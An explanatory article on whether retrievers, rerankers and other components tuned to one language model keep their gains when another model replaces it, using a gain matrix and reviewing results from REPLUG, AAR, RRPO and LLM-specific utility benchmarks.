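# Do AI components tuned to one model still work when that model is replaced?

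## What a change of model tests

Many AI systems are built around a language model, a program that produces text. Engineers connect it to other parts, such as a search program that finds documents for it, written instructions, and programs that score its answers. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines such compound AI systems as systems that tackle tasks with multiple interacting components. Engineers often improve one part by testing changes with the current language model and keeping whatever raises that model's score. When a different model replaces it, some of the improvement may be lost.

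In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers with the help of passages that a search program, the retriever, fetches from a collection of documents. In *REPLUG*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) tuned a retriever to one language model, OpenAI's GPT-3 Curie. The retriever converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. For training, the researchers cut 800,000 snippets of text in half. The retriever fetched 20 passages for each first half, and they scored each passage by the probability Curie gave the true second half with that passage in front. They then adjusted the retriever, but not Curie, to bring the retriever's distribution over the 20 passages closer to the one implied by Curie's scores. They did this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of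 how much one probability distribution differs from another. The retriever thus learned which passages help Curie predict text.

An operator may have to replace the model in Curie's position, here called A. Providers retire commercial models, often at short notice. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that Anthropic retired every Claude 3.x model between October 2025 and April 2026 with 60 to 114 days' warning. After the shutdown date, every request to a retired model fails. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with over a dozen products built on language models, where a forced migration occurs about every 12 months. An operator may also change models because of cost or to serve a new region where the old model is unavailable. In each case, the operator replaces A with model B and leaves the retriever unchanged.

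The retriever here is a *component*, a part of an AI system whose output another model, the *consumer*, uses. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) also uses "consumer" for the language model that reads retrieved passages. A, the consumer the engineers tuned the component to, is the *source model*, and B is the *target model*. Both terms follow Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2023), who trained a retriever on a small model to use it with larger ones in *Augmentation-Adapted Retriever Improves Generalization of Language Models as Generic Plug-In*. A *swap* replaces the source model with the target model and leaves the component unchanged.

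Other components stand in the same relation to the models that use them:

| Component | What it hands over | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Passages | Reader (the model that writes the answer) |
| Harness | Instructions, tools, memory | Agent model |
| Reward model | Rewards | Policy |
| Answer-writing model | Answers | Judge |

A *harness* is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent able to carry out a task over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula agentic LLM = LLM + harness. In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the harness into six parts: input assembly, tool use, text-generation settings, the order of model calls, memory, and output processing. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its coding product, Claude Code, describes Claude Code as the harness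 and Claude as the model inside it.

A *reward model* scores another model's outputs, usually after training on pairs of outputs that people have ranked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, uses those scores to train a second model, the *policy*, to produce outputs that score higher. A *judge* is a language model that grades or compares outputs. In the judge's row of the table, the component is the model that writes the answers. If its developers train it until one judge rates its answers highly, they have tuned it to that judge, and replacing the judge is a swap.

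### What tuning can pick up

Suppose the tuned retriever raises A's accuracy by ten points. It may have learned to find passages that state the answer clearly and correctly, which would improve almost any reader's results. This is *general usefulness*, and to establish it one needs a measure that does not depend on what models like, such as a check of answers against known facts. ("Like" and "prefer" are shorthand for measurable tendencies in a model's output.)

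The retriever may also have learned a *shared preference*, something that many models respond to in the same way whether or not it improves results. Length is a possible example. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language-model judges' scores for wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of a response, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Because the judges were scoring wordiness rather than quality, this shows a shared rating habit more than a shared liking for length. In either case, using a panel of judges averages out their individual errors but keeps any bias they all have.

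Lastly, the component may have learned an *idiosyncratic preference*, something that helps A in particular, such as a layout that A parses well or a set of facts missing from A's training data. These preferences can differ a lot between models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models' rankings of the same prompts had a Kendall's W of only 0.238, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

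A test on the source model cannot separate these. If the score is A's accuracy, a rise shows that the passages helped A, but not whether they would help another model. If the score is a model's own approval or attention, a rise may not mean that anything improved. Yu and colleagues used the source model's attention to each document as a measure of that document's value, but warn that a model may attend to readable documents over informative ones. Judges raise a similar problem. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge that ranks its own text first may be biased or may have written the best text.

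Replacing model A with model B identifies components that suited only A, because they stop helping on B. But a component may keep scoring well either because it is generally useful or because both models share a preference for it. If the score measures approval, testing on more models will not distinguish these two explanations.

### The gain matrix

To measure what survives, one needs at least two models and a component tuned on each. Write S(m, c) for the score of model m with component c, and c₀ for the untuned component. The *gain* from a component tuned on model i, when model j uses it, is

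G(i, j) = S(j, cᵢ) − S(j, c₀).

Set out with the tuned-on models as rows and the using models as columns, the gains form a matrix. Here is one with invented numbers, in percentage points:

| | Used by A | Used by B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on A | 10 | 6 |
| Tuned on B | 5 | 9 |

*Retention* is the target's gain from the transferred component divided by its gain from a component tuned on the target itself. For the swap from A to B, retention is 6/9, or 67%, with both numbers taken from B's column. Dividing 6 by 10, along the row, would mix the effect of the swap with every other difference between A and B, including how much each can gain from any retriever. From B to A, retention is 5/10, or 50%, so a swap can lose a larger share of the gain in one direction than in the other.

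Unlike retention, which is a ratio, the *own-tuning advantage* is a difference. It is 9 − 6 = 3 points on B and 10 − 5 = 5 points on A, for an average of 4. This average also equals the mean of the diagonal, 9.5, minus the mean of the other two cells, 5.5. If the component tuned on A were better on both models, its whole row would be higher, and if B benefited more from every component, its whole column would be higher. Either shift would raise both means equally and cancel out of the difference, leaving only the part of the gain that depends on matching a component with the model it was tuned on.

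*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) tested four small models on four programming tasks, using each model's own prompts and prompts borrowed from another model. A model's own prompt raised its score by 3.5 points on average, and a borrowed prompt raised it by 1.3. The own-tuning advantage was therefore 2.2 points, and retention, calculated from the two averages, was about 37%. On one task, predicting a program's input from its output, the models' own prompts raised scores by 3.5 points but borrowed prompts lowered them by 0.7, so retention was negative.

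The share of the gain that carries over to a new model can also exceed 100%. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, found that a prompt tuned on Jev 1.13 raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's puzzle accuracy by 3.10 points. The best optimizer they ran on DeepSeek itself raised it by 1.79 points. Tuning on the target model therefore gives a baseline for comparison but not necessarily the best result, because an optimizer can miss better prompts even for the model it runs on.

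### Baselines and room to improve

The gains in the matrix should be measured against the same model with an untuned retriever. B may be a better model than A, in which case the system's score goes up after the swap even if the tuning has become worthless. Comparing B with the tuned retriever to B without any retriever avoids that problem, but it credits the tuning with gains that an untuned retriever would also have produced. Suppose that in the invented example the untuned retriever adds 20 points to B, and the two tuned retrievers add 26 and 29. Retention then appears to be 26/29, or 90%. Subtracting the untuned retriever's 20 points leaves gains of 6 and 9 from tuning, so the true figure is still 6/9, or 67%.

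Yu and colleagues report all the numbers needed for one such comparison. They tuned a retriever on a model with 250 million parameters, then tested it with InstructGPT, which has 175 billion, on exam questions in 57 subjects. InstructGPT scored 60.2% alone, 61.6% with the untuned retriever and 62.2% with the tuned one, so tuning accounts for 0.6 of the two-point gain. For prompts, the equivalent baseline is the original, untuned prompt on the new model. Faisal and colleagues used this baseline, as did Lesort and colleagues, whose original prompt was a single sentence asking for the best move.

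Even with the right baseline, a small gain may mean either that the component works poorly with the model or that the model had little room to improve. Zhang and colleagues define a passage's usefulness to a model as the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it. If the model already answers a question correctly, that difference cannot be positive, however good the passage is. Similarly, a model that already scores high on a whole test has little left to gain. In experiments by Faisal and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B predicted the output of programs correctly 89.8% of the time with the original prompt, and a prompt tuned for it brought no improvement. Qwen3-4B started at 44.7% on predicting program errors and gained 11.5 points from a prompt tuned for it.

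A low starting score does not guarantee a large gain. GPT-4o Mini solved under 6% of the chess puzzles that Lesort and colleagues set, and none of six optimizers raised its score by as much as a tenth of a point. The consumer must be able to use what the component supplies. This is a reason to divide by the target's gain from its own tuning, which reflects both its room to improve and its ability to do so. When that gain is close to zero, small errors can change the ratio greatly, and the experiment provides little evidence about transfer.

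### Two ways to lose a gain

In the invented matrix, B gets 6 points from A's component and 9 from its own. The 3-point gap could have two causes. The component may be fitted to A's limitations. If A made good use only of passages with the answer in the first line, the retriever learned to rank such passages first, and it now passes over better ones that B could have used. Alternatively, B may need passages that A did not. If A could already answer questions on a subject without retrieved passages and B cannot, A's responses never trained the retriever to find passages on that subject.

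A component tuned on model A may do worse on model B because it carries over habits suited to A, or because it lacks something B needs. Both problems can produce the same total score, so telling them apart requires comparing results question by question. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, a component tuned on B corrects nine answers that B got wrong with the untuned component, and spoils none. A's component might correct the same nine but spoil three that were right before, which suggests that habits from A are interfering. Or it might correct only six and spoil none, which suggests that B has a need that tuning on A never covered. An engineer might be able to fix the first problem by removing something from the component, but the second requires new tuning on B.

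Faisal and colleagues also split each target model's errors by whether the source model had made them too. Borrowed prompts corrected 47.3% of the errors that only the target had made, but 21.3% of the shared ones. A component tuned on one model can therefore sometimes correct errors that only the replacement makes. The shared errors may have been corrected less often just because those questions are harder.

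### Three views of the results

Research on swaps supports three broad answers, whose names here are only shorthand for reported findings. On the *shared-usefulness view*, a component tuned on one model mostly learns what helps most models. Yu and colleagues concluded this from the overlap between the documents that different models favour. On the *model-specific view*, what helps differs from model to model, so tuning does not carry over in full. Zhang and colleagues found that each of their four models answered best with passages selected for that model. On the *pair-fit view*, a component's value depends on which model uses it. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that trains one policy well can train another slowly.

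A single experiment can support more than one of these. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) studied models trained to write advice for other models. The advice improved the results of models from other providers, but it gave the most help to the model the advisor had trained with.

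## The case that models find the same things useful

The best evidence that different models find the same things useful comes from retrievers. A retriever tuned on one model's responses may learn to find passages that help any model, or it may learn something narrower, depending partly on which response the engineers train on.

### From a model's response to a training signal

A language model does not label passages as helpful or unhelpful, so researchers have to infer this from what it does with them. For REPLUG, Shi and colleagues used the probability that GPT-3 Curie gave to the true second half of a text. Call the first half x, the second half y and a retrieved passage d. The retriever yields a similarity s(d, x) between the embeddings of the passage and the text, and Curie yields a probability P(y | d, x). A standard formula, the softmax, turns each set of 20 numbers into a probability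 distribution over the passages:

R(d) = exp(s(d, x)/γ) / Σ exp(s(d′, x)/γ)

Q(d) = exp(P(y | d, x)/β) / Σ exp(P(y | d′, x)/β)

The sums run over the 20 passages. The constants γ and β, both 0.1 here, control how strongly each distribution favours its top passages. Training then reduces their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(R ‖ Q) = Σ R(d) log [R(d)/Q(d)]

Suppose there are three passages, and Curie gives the correct continuation a probability of 0.5 when shown the first, 0.4 when shown the second and 0.3 when shown the third. (These numbers are invented, and far higher than a long continuation would get.) Q is then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the retriever's own distribution is 20%, 30% and 50%, most of the divergence comes from the third passage, which has half of the retriever's probability but helped Curie least. Each training step adjusts the retriever to move the first passage's embedding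 closer to the query's and the third's further away. Because these adjustments also make the collection's stored embeddings out of date, Shi and colleagues recomputed them every 3,000 steps.

Yu and colleagues trained their Augmentation-Adapted Retriever (AAR) using attention instead of probability. Their small source model was Flan-T5 Base, and the questions came from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries for which people have marked good passages. For each question, the retriever fetched ten passages. Flan-T5 encoded each one separately, then used all ten encodings as it wrote its answer. Attention weights determine how much each piece of the input contributes at a given step. The researchers averaged the weights on each passage as the model produced the first word of its answer, and took the two passages with the highest averages as the model's preferred ones.

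They added the passages that people had marked and used the combined set as positive examples. For negative examples, they used passages from the retriever's top 100 that were not in the positive set. Contrastive training then raised the similarity between each question and its positive passages relative to the negative ones. Of the mixtures they tried, the combination worked best and human-marked passages alone worked worst.

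### What a small model taught the retriever

Yu and colleagues tested AAR on models and tasks that were not used to train it. The largest model, InstructGPT, gained two points on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, its score rose from 34.7% to 52.0%. Two models from other developers, OPT and GPT-neo, each gained about 20 points on PopQA.

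They also tried tuning the retriever on the target model itself. This could triple the resources needed for training and did not significantly improve results on MMLU. In terms of the gain matrix, the own-tuning advantage was close to zero, as expected if the retriever had learned something generally useful from tuning on the small source model.

To explain the result, Yu and colleagues compared the passages that different models preferred. They measured overlap as the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was over 55% between Flan-T5 models of different sizes, but about 13% between models and people. For example, when the question was what happens if you miss your cruise ship, people had marked a passage that advises going to the terminal and speaking to the port agents. The model's top passage explained that the cruise line will not pay for travel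 to the next port.

An overlap of 55% is well above the roughly 14% expected if two models each picked two passages at random from the same ten. The comparison with people is less informative because the sets can differ in size. If people marked one passage and the model picked two, the overlap could not exceed 50% even with full agreement. A more serious limitation is that all the models compared belong to the Flan-T5 family, and models closer in size overlapped more, so the figures are weak evidence about a swap between models from different companies. They also measure attention rather than how much a passage helps with the answer.

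### How much of the gain came from tuning

The headline gains compare AAR with no retriever at all. Most of InstructGPT's gain on MMLU came from the untuned retriever, an existing one called ANCE, and the same is true of the smaller models:

| Target model | No retriever | Untuned | Tuned | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base (250M) | 36.1 | 43.0 | 44.8 | 1.8 |
| Flan-T5 Large (780M) | 44.8 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 1.2 |
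| Flan-T5 XL (3B) | 51.2 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 0.9 |
| InstructGPT (175B) | 60.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 0.6 |

InstructGPT's 0.6-point gain amounts to about nine questions on a test of 1,531. The gain from tuning shrinks with each step away from the source model, perhaps because some of what the retriever learned suits only small models. But the benefit of the untuned retriever also shrinks, from 6.9 points to 1.4, so larger models may have less to gain from retrieved passages. With gains this small, a modest advantage from tuning the retriever to each model directly would also be hard to detect.

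When the researchers started from Contriever, a different retriever, tuning added 0.7, 1.1 and 0.3 points for the three Flan-T5 models, with no steady decline. The gain for InstructGPT was 1.0, but this number is doubtful because the paper prints the same five scores for InstructGPT with untuned Contriever as for InstructGPT with a few worked examples and no retriever. One of those rows is probably a copying error.

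The large PopQA gains also depend a lot on factors other than tuning, including the corpus searched and the retriever AAR is built on. AAR raised Flan-T5 Base to 37.7% when it searched Wikipedia but only to 13.6% when it searched MS MARCO, which lacks many of the facts needed to answer the questions. InstructGPT reached 52.0% with AAR built on ANCE and 43.9% with AAR built on Contriever, although both versions had the same kind of tuning.

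REPLUG tested a retriever tuned to GPT-3 Curie with eight OpenAI models, from GPT-2 Small to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 Davinci, and measured how well they predicted text. The untuned retriever reduced their prediction error by 4.7% on average, and the tuned one by 7.7%. If tuning had mainly suited the retriever to Curie, Curie should have gained the most from it. Replacing the untuned retriever with the tuned one lowered Curie's error by about 3.5%, but it lowered GPT-2 Small's by 4.0% and GPT-2 Large's by 5.2%. The other five models gained between 1.8% and 2.6%. The results show no clear advantage for Curie, though the percentages for individual models come from rounded scores and all eight models are from one developer.

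The gains from tuning were again small on question answering. Codex, another OpenAI model, scored 68.3% on MMLU without a retriever, 71.4% with the untuned retriever and 71.8% with the tuned one.

### Readers from other developers

Later experiments tested whether retrievers tuned to one developer's model also help other developers' models. *Fine-Grained Guidance for Retrievers* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to train three retrievers with a method called FiGRet. GPT-3.5 graded passages for relevance, completeness and freedom from irrelevant material. It also wrote extra training examples, such as a version of a passage with the irrelevant parts removed. Averaged over the three retrievers, the training raised results on five tests by 0.9 points for GPT-3.5, 1.3 for Meta's Llama-3-8B and 1.4 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

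The models that had no part in the training gained at least as much as the teacher. However, the retrievers learned from GPT-3.5's grading of passages by stated criteria, not from how it used those passages to answer questions. The experiment shows that one model's judgement of a passage can be useful to others, which is slightly different from the claim that AAR tests.

The same paper contains an independent retest of AAR. Compared with untuned Contriever, AAR changed the average score by −0.2 points for GPT-3.5, +0.4 for Llama and +0.3 for Claude. For all three models, AAR raised scores on four of the tests and lowered them on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Tuning on a small Flan-T5 model therefore helped and hurt models from different developers on the same tests.

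The most informative recent test is of a reranker, a program that reorders the passages a retriever has found and passes on the best few. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains one with a method called RRPO. The reranker chooses passages one at a time from 100 candidates. After each choice, the reader answers the question from the passages chosen so far, and the reranker receives a reward based on how well the answer matches the correct one. RRPO subtracts the reward that the original reranker's choices would have earned, so training favours choices that improve on the original. This reward is closer to a measure of general usefulness than attention is, because it depends on correct answers, but it also depends on one reader's ability to get from the passages to the answer.

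Wu and colleagues trained one reranker on Qwen2.5-3B and another on Qwen2.5-7B, and tested both with three readers on HotpotQA. These are the gains over the untuned reranker, in percentage points of exactly correct answers:

| | Used by 3B | Used by 7B | Used by 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on 3B | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Tuned on 7B | 1.07 | 1.79 | 1.43 |

Retention is 69% for a swap from the 3B model to the 7B model, and 139% in the other direction. The own-tuning advantage is 0.56 points on the 7B model and −0.30 on the 3B model, for an average of 0.13. The standard deviation across training runs was 0.09, so there is almost no sign that matching the reranker to its reader mattered. The reranker tuned on the 7B model was better for both models, perhaps because the larger model's answers gave less noisy feedback. For an operator moving between these models, the choice of model for tuning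 the reranker would matter more than the choice of reader.

The reranker tuned on Qwen2.5-7B also improved the answers of Llama-3.1, GLM-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that it recognises informative text whichever model uses it. The result is good evidence that some of the gain carries over between models from different developers, but it doesn't show how much, because they did not tune a reranker on any of the other models for comparison. Changing the layout of the prompt made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.5 and 1.7 points from the tuned reranker with two alternative layouts, compared with 1.8 with the original.

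Similar results exist for agents that search several times before answering. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, ranked training passages first by whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B then reached the right final answer, and second by relevance scores from a much larger model. Their retriever outperformed others, including REPLUG's, when paired with different search agents. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) extends the finding to a critic, a model that gives an agent feedback as it works. A critic trained with Qwen3-4B raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B on multi-step questions from 28.4% to 41.6%, while an untrained critic raised it to 34.8%.

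Nearly all of these tests use questions with short factual answers. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), rerankers tuned to help models generate answers beat ordinary ones on standard question-answering tests but not on deep research tasks. An operator who adopts a new model for harder work could therefore lose the advantage of tuning even if the same passages help both models.

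### A component that did not transfer

The clearest counterexample is *Bridging the Preference Gap between Retrievers and LLMs* (Ke, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which places a separate "bridge" model between the retriever and the reader. The bridge receives the question and five retrieved passages and outputs a list of passage numbers, so it can reorder, repeat or omit passages. The researchers first trained it on lists they built by repeatedly adding whichever passage most improved the reader's result. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the reader's score as the reward.

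The reader in training was Google's PaLM 2-S. Ke and colleagues then tested the bridge on a smaller model from the same family, PaLM 2-XXS, and compared it with a bridge tuned on that model. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from PaLM 2-XXS:

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 12.13 | 14.57 |
| Untuned retriever, no bridge | 31.91 | 23.17 |
| Bridge tuned on PaLM 2-S | 30.63 | 24.55 |
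| Bridge tuned on PaLM 2-XXS | 39.88 | 28.69 |

On HotpotQA, the transferred bridge kept 25% of the available gain. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it did worse than using no bridge, so retention was −16%.

A likely reason is that the bridge can withhold passages. The untuned retriever's passages lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on HotpotQA from 28.0% to 25.8% but raised PaLM 2-XXS's from 14.6% to 23.2%. Training on the larger model would therefore have rewarded the bridge for discarding passages that the smaller one needed. Ke and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the other results. The retrievers and rerankers that transferred well all return a fixed number of passages, so they only have to select the best ones. The best passages may be largely the same for different models, even if the models differ in how much help they need. The bridge's score could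 also fall further when the model changed, because tuning it on the target model gained eight points on Natural Questions, compared with one or two for most of the retrievers and rerankers.

Results from newer models suggest that the same passages help them all, though which passages help most may differ. Zhou (2026), in *Preference Is Not Intervention*, gave nine readers, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same passages for 100 questions. The passages raised every reader's average score by between 17 and 39 points on F1, a measure of how closely an answer's words match the correct ones. In a further test on 50 questions, readers scored 3.1 points higher with passages chosen from their own results than with passages chosen from other readers' results. Zhou chose and tested the passages on the same questions, which favours a reader's own selection. The 3.1-point difference is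 small compared with the gain from having passages at all, but larger than the 2.0 points of F1 that RRPO's tuning added for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA.

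## The case that each model needs something different

A passage that helps most models can still be useless to one that already knows the answer. Information scientists have distinguished a document's relevance from its usefulness since at least 1971, when William Cooper described relevance in terms of topic and usefulness in terms of what the reader gets from the document. *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with three passages for the question of why leaves change colour. One describes the reds and yellows of autumn, another explains that trees stop producing chlorophyll, which exposes other pigments, and the third mentions the tourists who come to look. All three are relevant, but only the one about chlorophyll helps answer the question.

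That judgement takes no account of who is reading. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang and colleagues made the reader part of the definition. The usefulness of passage d to language model L for question q is

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

Here L(q, d) and L(q, ∅) are the model's answers with and without the passage. Acc is 1 if the answer contains the correct fact and 0 if it doesn't. A passage counts as useful only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

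Suppose an answer to the question about leaves is correct if it mentions the loss of chlorophyll. Model A knows this, but model B, without help, answers that frost changes the colour. Add an invented passage that wrongly gives frost as the cause, and suppose that both models follow it:

| Passage | Usefulness to A | Usefulness to B |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the loss of chlorophyll | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
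| Describes autumn colours | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Gives frost as the cause | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

B has one useful passage and A has none. The two models may be equally good at reading, since they differ only in the information they already had.

### Scores with each model's own passages

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to build a benchmark for four models: Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. The main comparison uses factual questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. For each question, a retriever fetched 20 passages, and the researchers added the passages that people had marked as relevant. They then gave each model one passage at a time. The passages that corrected a model's answer form its useful set, which averages about two passages on Natural Questions.

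The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions:

| Model | No passages | All 20 retrieved | Human-chosen | Own useful set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 36.2 | 58.1 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 58.4 | 67.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.4 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.5 | 64.1 | 73.6 | 82.2 |

Every model did about nine to eleven points better with its own set than with the human-chosen passages. When the researchers gave each model the sets they had built for the others, it generally did worse than with the human-chosen passages. If this holds for retrievers in use, an operator who changes models would be better off with a retriever tuned to no particular model than with one tuned to the old model.

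The sets of useful passages overlapped more between models from the same family. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B's set shared an average of 1.19 passages with Qwen3-14B's and 1.11 with Qwen3-32B's, but only 0.94 with Llama's. Yu and colleagues' measure, calculated from the average set sizes, gives overlaps of about 37%, 34% and 29%. These are well below the figure of over 55% for Flan-T5 models, but that figure is for passages the models attended to rather than passages that corrected their answers.

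To explain why a model might fail to use a correct passage, Zhang and colleagues looked at perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Among the passages that people had marked as relevant, those in a model's useful set tended to have lower perplexity for that model than the rest. The difference was clearest on Natural Questions and less distinct on MS MARCO.

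Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get less from text that is harder for them to process. But a clearly written passage probably has low perplexity for most models, so the pattern could also come from something all four models share. Within the Qwen3 family, the models that answered better also had lower perplexity on the same passages, which looks more like a difference in ability than in which text suits each model. The evidence for individual needs would be stronger if passages with unusually low perplexity for Llama, compared with Qwen3, also helped Llama more than they helped Qwen3.

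### Knowledge gaps

The main problem with the transfer result is that the definition of a useful passage excludes every passage on a question the model can already answer. Llama answered 36.2% of Natural Questions without help, so its useful set is empty for at least that share. The scores suggest the researchers kept these questions in the comparison and let the model answer from memory. Without these questions, each model's score with its own set would be close to 100%, because every remaining question would come with passages that had already produced a correct answer.

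Qwen3-8B can answer only 24.7% of the questions from memory. On at least 11.5% of the questions, Llama can answer from memory but Qwen3-8B can't. If Qwen3-8B were given Llama's passages, it would get no passage for these questions and would answer them wrongly. With its own useful set, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 72% of the questions it couldn't answer alone. At that rate, the missing passages would lower its accuracy by at least eight percentage points, even if the two models used passages in the same way.

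On TriviaQA, where the models know more of the answers, the difference in their knowledge is enough to make Llama's passages worse for Qwen3-8B than the human-chosen ones. Llama answered 75.5% of the questions from memory and Qwen3-8B answered 59.2%. With Llama's passages, Qwen3-8B would have nothing to read on at least 16.3% of the questions, all of which it gets wrong without help. It could therefore score at most 83.7%, compared with the 88.0% it scored with the human-chosen passages.

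What a model already knows also affects how its own set compares with the human-chosen passages. A passage can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. When Llama received all 20 retrieved passages, it kept only 79.6% of the correct answers it had given from memory on MS MARCO, and 62.9% on 2WikiQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Zhang and colleagues found that human-chosen passages also made models lose some of the answers they knew. A model's own set avoids this loss because it contains no passages for questions the model can answer from memory.

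These differences between models are real, but they matter much less for a retriever that always returns the same number of passages than for a component that can withhold them, like Ke and colleagues' bridge. The retriever may choose passages badly for the new model, but the bridge might give it none because the old model could answer without them.

Comparing the models only on questions that neither can answer from memory would rule out differences in knowledge. If another model's passages still did worse, the cause would have to be a difference in how the models use text. This would also make the overlap figures easier to interpret. Two models can't share a useful passage on a question that one of them can already answer from memory, so the greater overlap within the Qwen3 family may partly reflect similar gaps in knowledge.

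### Passages chosen with the answers in hand

The way the researchers chose passages also favors each model's own set. They knew the correct answers, and they added a passage to a model's set only after the model had used it to answer correctly. They then tested the model on the same question with the same passage, using settings meant to make it repeat its answers. A model's score with its own set is therefore close to the share of questions it can answer either from memory or with at least one of the available passages. Passages from another model's set were not screened this way with the model being tested.

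Some of the successes may be luck, because a passage might happen to mention the right name and a model might pick that name for no good reason. A fairer experiment would choose passages using one wording of each question and test them with another. If a model's own set then had a smaller advantage, part of the original result would have come from the selection procedure. Zhou's experiment with nine readers has the same weakness.

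Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of the passages in the models' useful sets contain generally useful information for the question. They suspect that people didn't mark these passages because they never saw them. The human-chosen and model-specific sets therefore differ partly because the human annotators' coverage was incomplete. On Natural Questions, adding the human-marked passages to the retrieved ones raised Llama's score with its own set from 76.2% to 80.3%, so a model's own set also improves when it is drawn from a larger pool.

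### Selection without the answers

A search system in use doesn't know the correct answers, so choosing passages to suit a particular model requires another way to tell which ones will help it. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to pick out the passages useful to it. The prompt required each chosen passage to help produce a correct answer and to contain information new to the model. In the version that generally worked best, the model saw all 20 passages and a provisional answer it had written from them.

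The researchers scored these choices with F1, which combines the share of chosen passages that were useful with the share of useful passages that the model chose. On Natural Questions, the four models scored between 50% and 58%. These scores exclude questions for which no passage was useful. For those questions, the researchers measured how often a model correctly rejected all 20 passages. On Natural Questions, every model did so less than 2% of the time. Judging passages one at a time raised the figure to 10% at most. The models therefore nearly always failed to follow the instruction to reject information they already had, which is the part of the definition that depends most on the individual model.

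The practical benefit was correspondingly small. Across six question sets, giving models only the passages they had selected from the full list, instead of all 20, raised average scores by 0.4 to 1.1 points. On Natural Questions, the useful sets that the researchers had found among the same 20 passages raised scores by 14 to 18 points. A method that could find those sets without knowing the answers would be very valuable, but the models' own judgements fell far short of that.

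The models' selections also transferred well. Llama answered better with passages selected by Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B than with its own selections, though the advantage was weak on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this goes against their starting hypothesis that retrieval must suit each model. A more capable model seems to be better at recognising good passages, and that can matter more than whether the model that selects the passages also reads them. Likewise, the reranker that Wu and colleagues tuned on the larger model worked better for both readers.

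Zhang and colleagues also tested attention, the signal that Yu and colleagues used to train their retriever. For Llama and Qwen3-8B, ranking passages by how much the model attended to them put fewer useful ones near the top than the original retrieval order did. Yu and colleagues used an older kind of model and measured attention only at the first word of the answer, so this result doesn't apply directly to their method. But it suggests that two models can attend to the same passages even when different ones are useful to each.

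*Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the researchers behind the benchmark, presents the choice as a trade-off. Training for general usefulness should carry over better to other models but may not get the best results from any one of them. Training for one model's needs may improve that model's results but make transfer worse. The evidence so far supports the first claim better than the second, because the large advantage of model-specific passages comes from choosing them with the answers already known.

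### Agreement about harmful passages

One way to reduce the influence of prior knowledge is to ask which passages mislead a model. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, tested seven models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a question with one irrelevant passage and told it to answer from the passage, or to output a fixed refusal if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is

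DE(p) = 1 − P(refusal | q, p)

where q is the question and p is the passage. A score near 1 means that the model almost always tries to answer. The researchers used the scores only to compare passages for the same question, so a model's existing knowledge should raise or lower all of them by similar amounts.

The models ranked the passages in very similar orders, so Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction is mostly a property of the passage. Even when the correct passage was present, adding a highly distracting one reduced accuracy on Natural Questions by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model.

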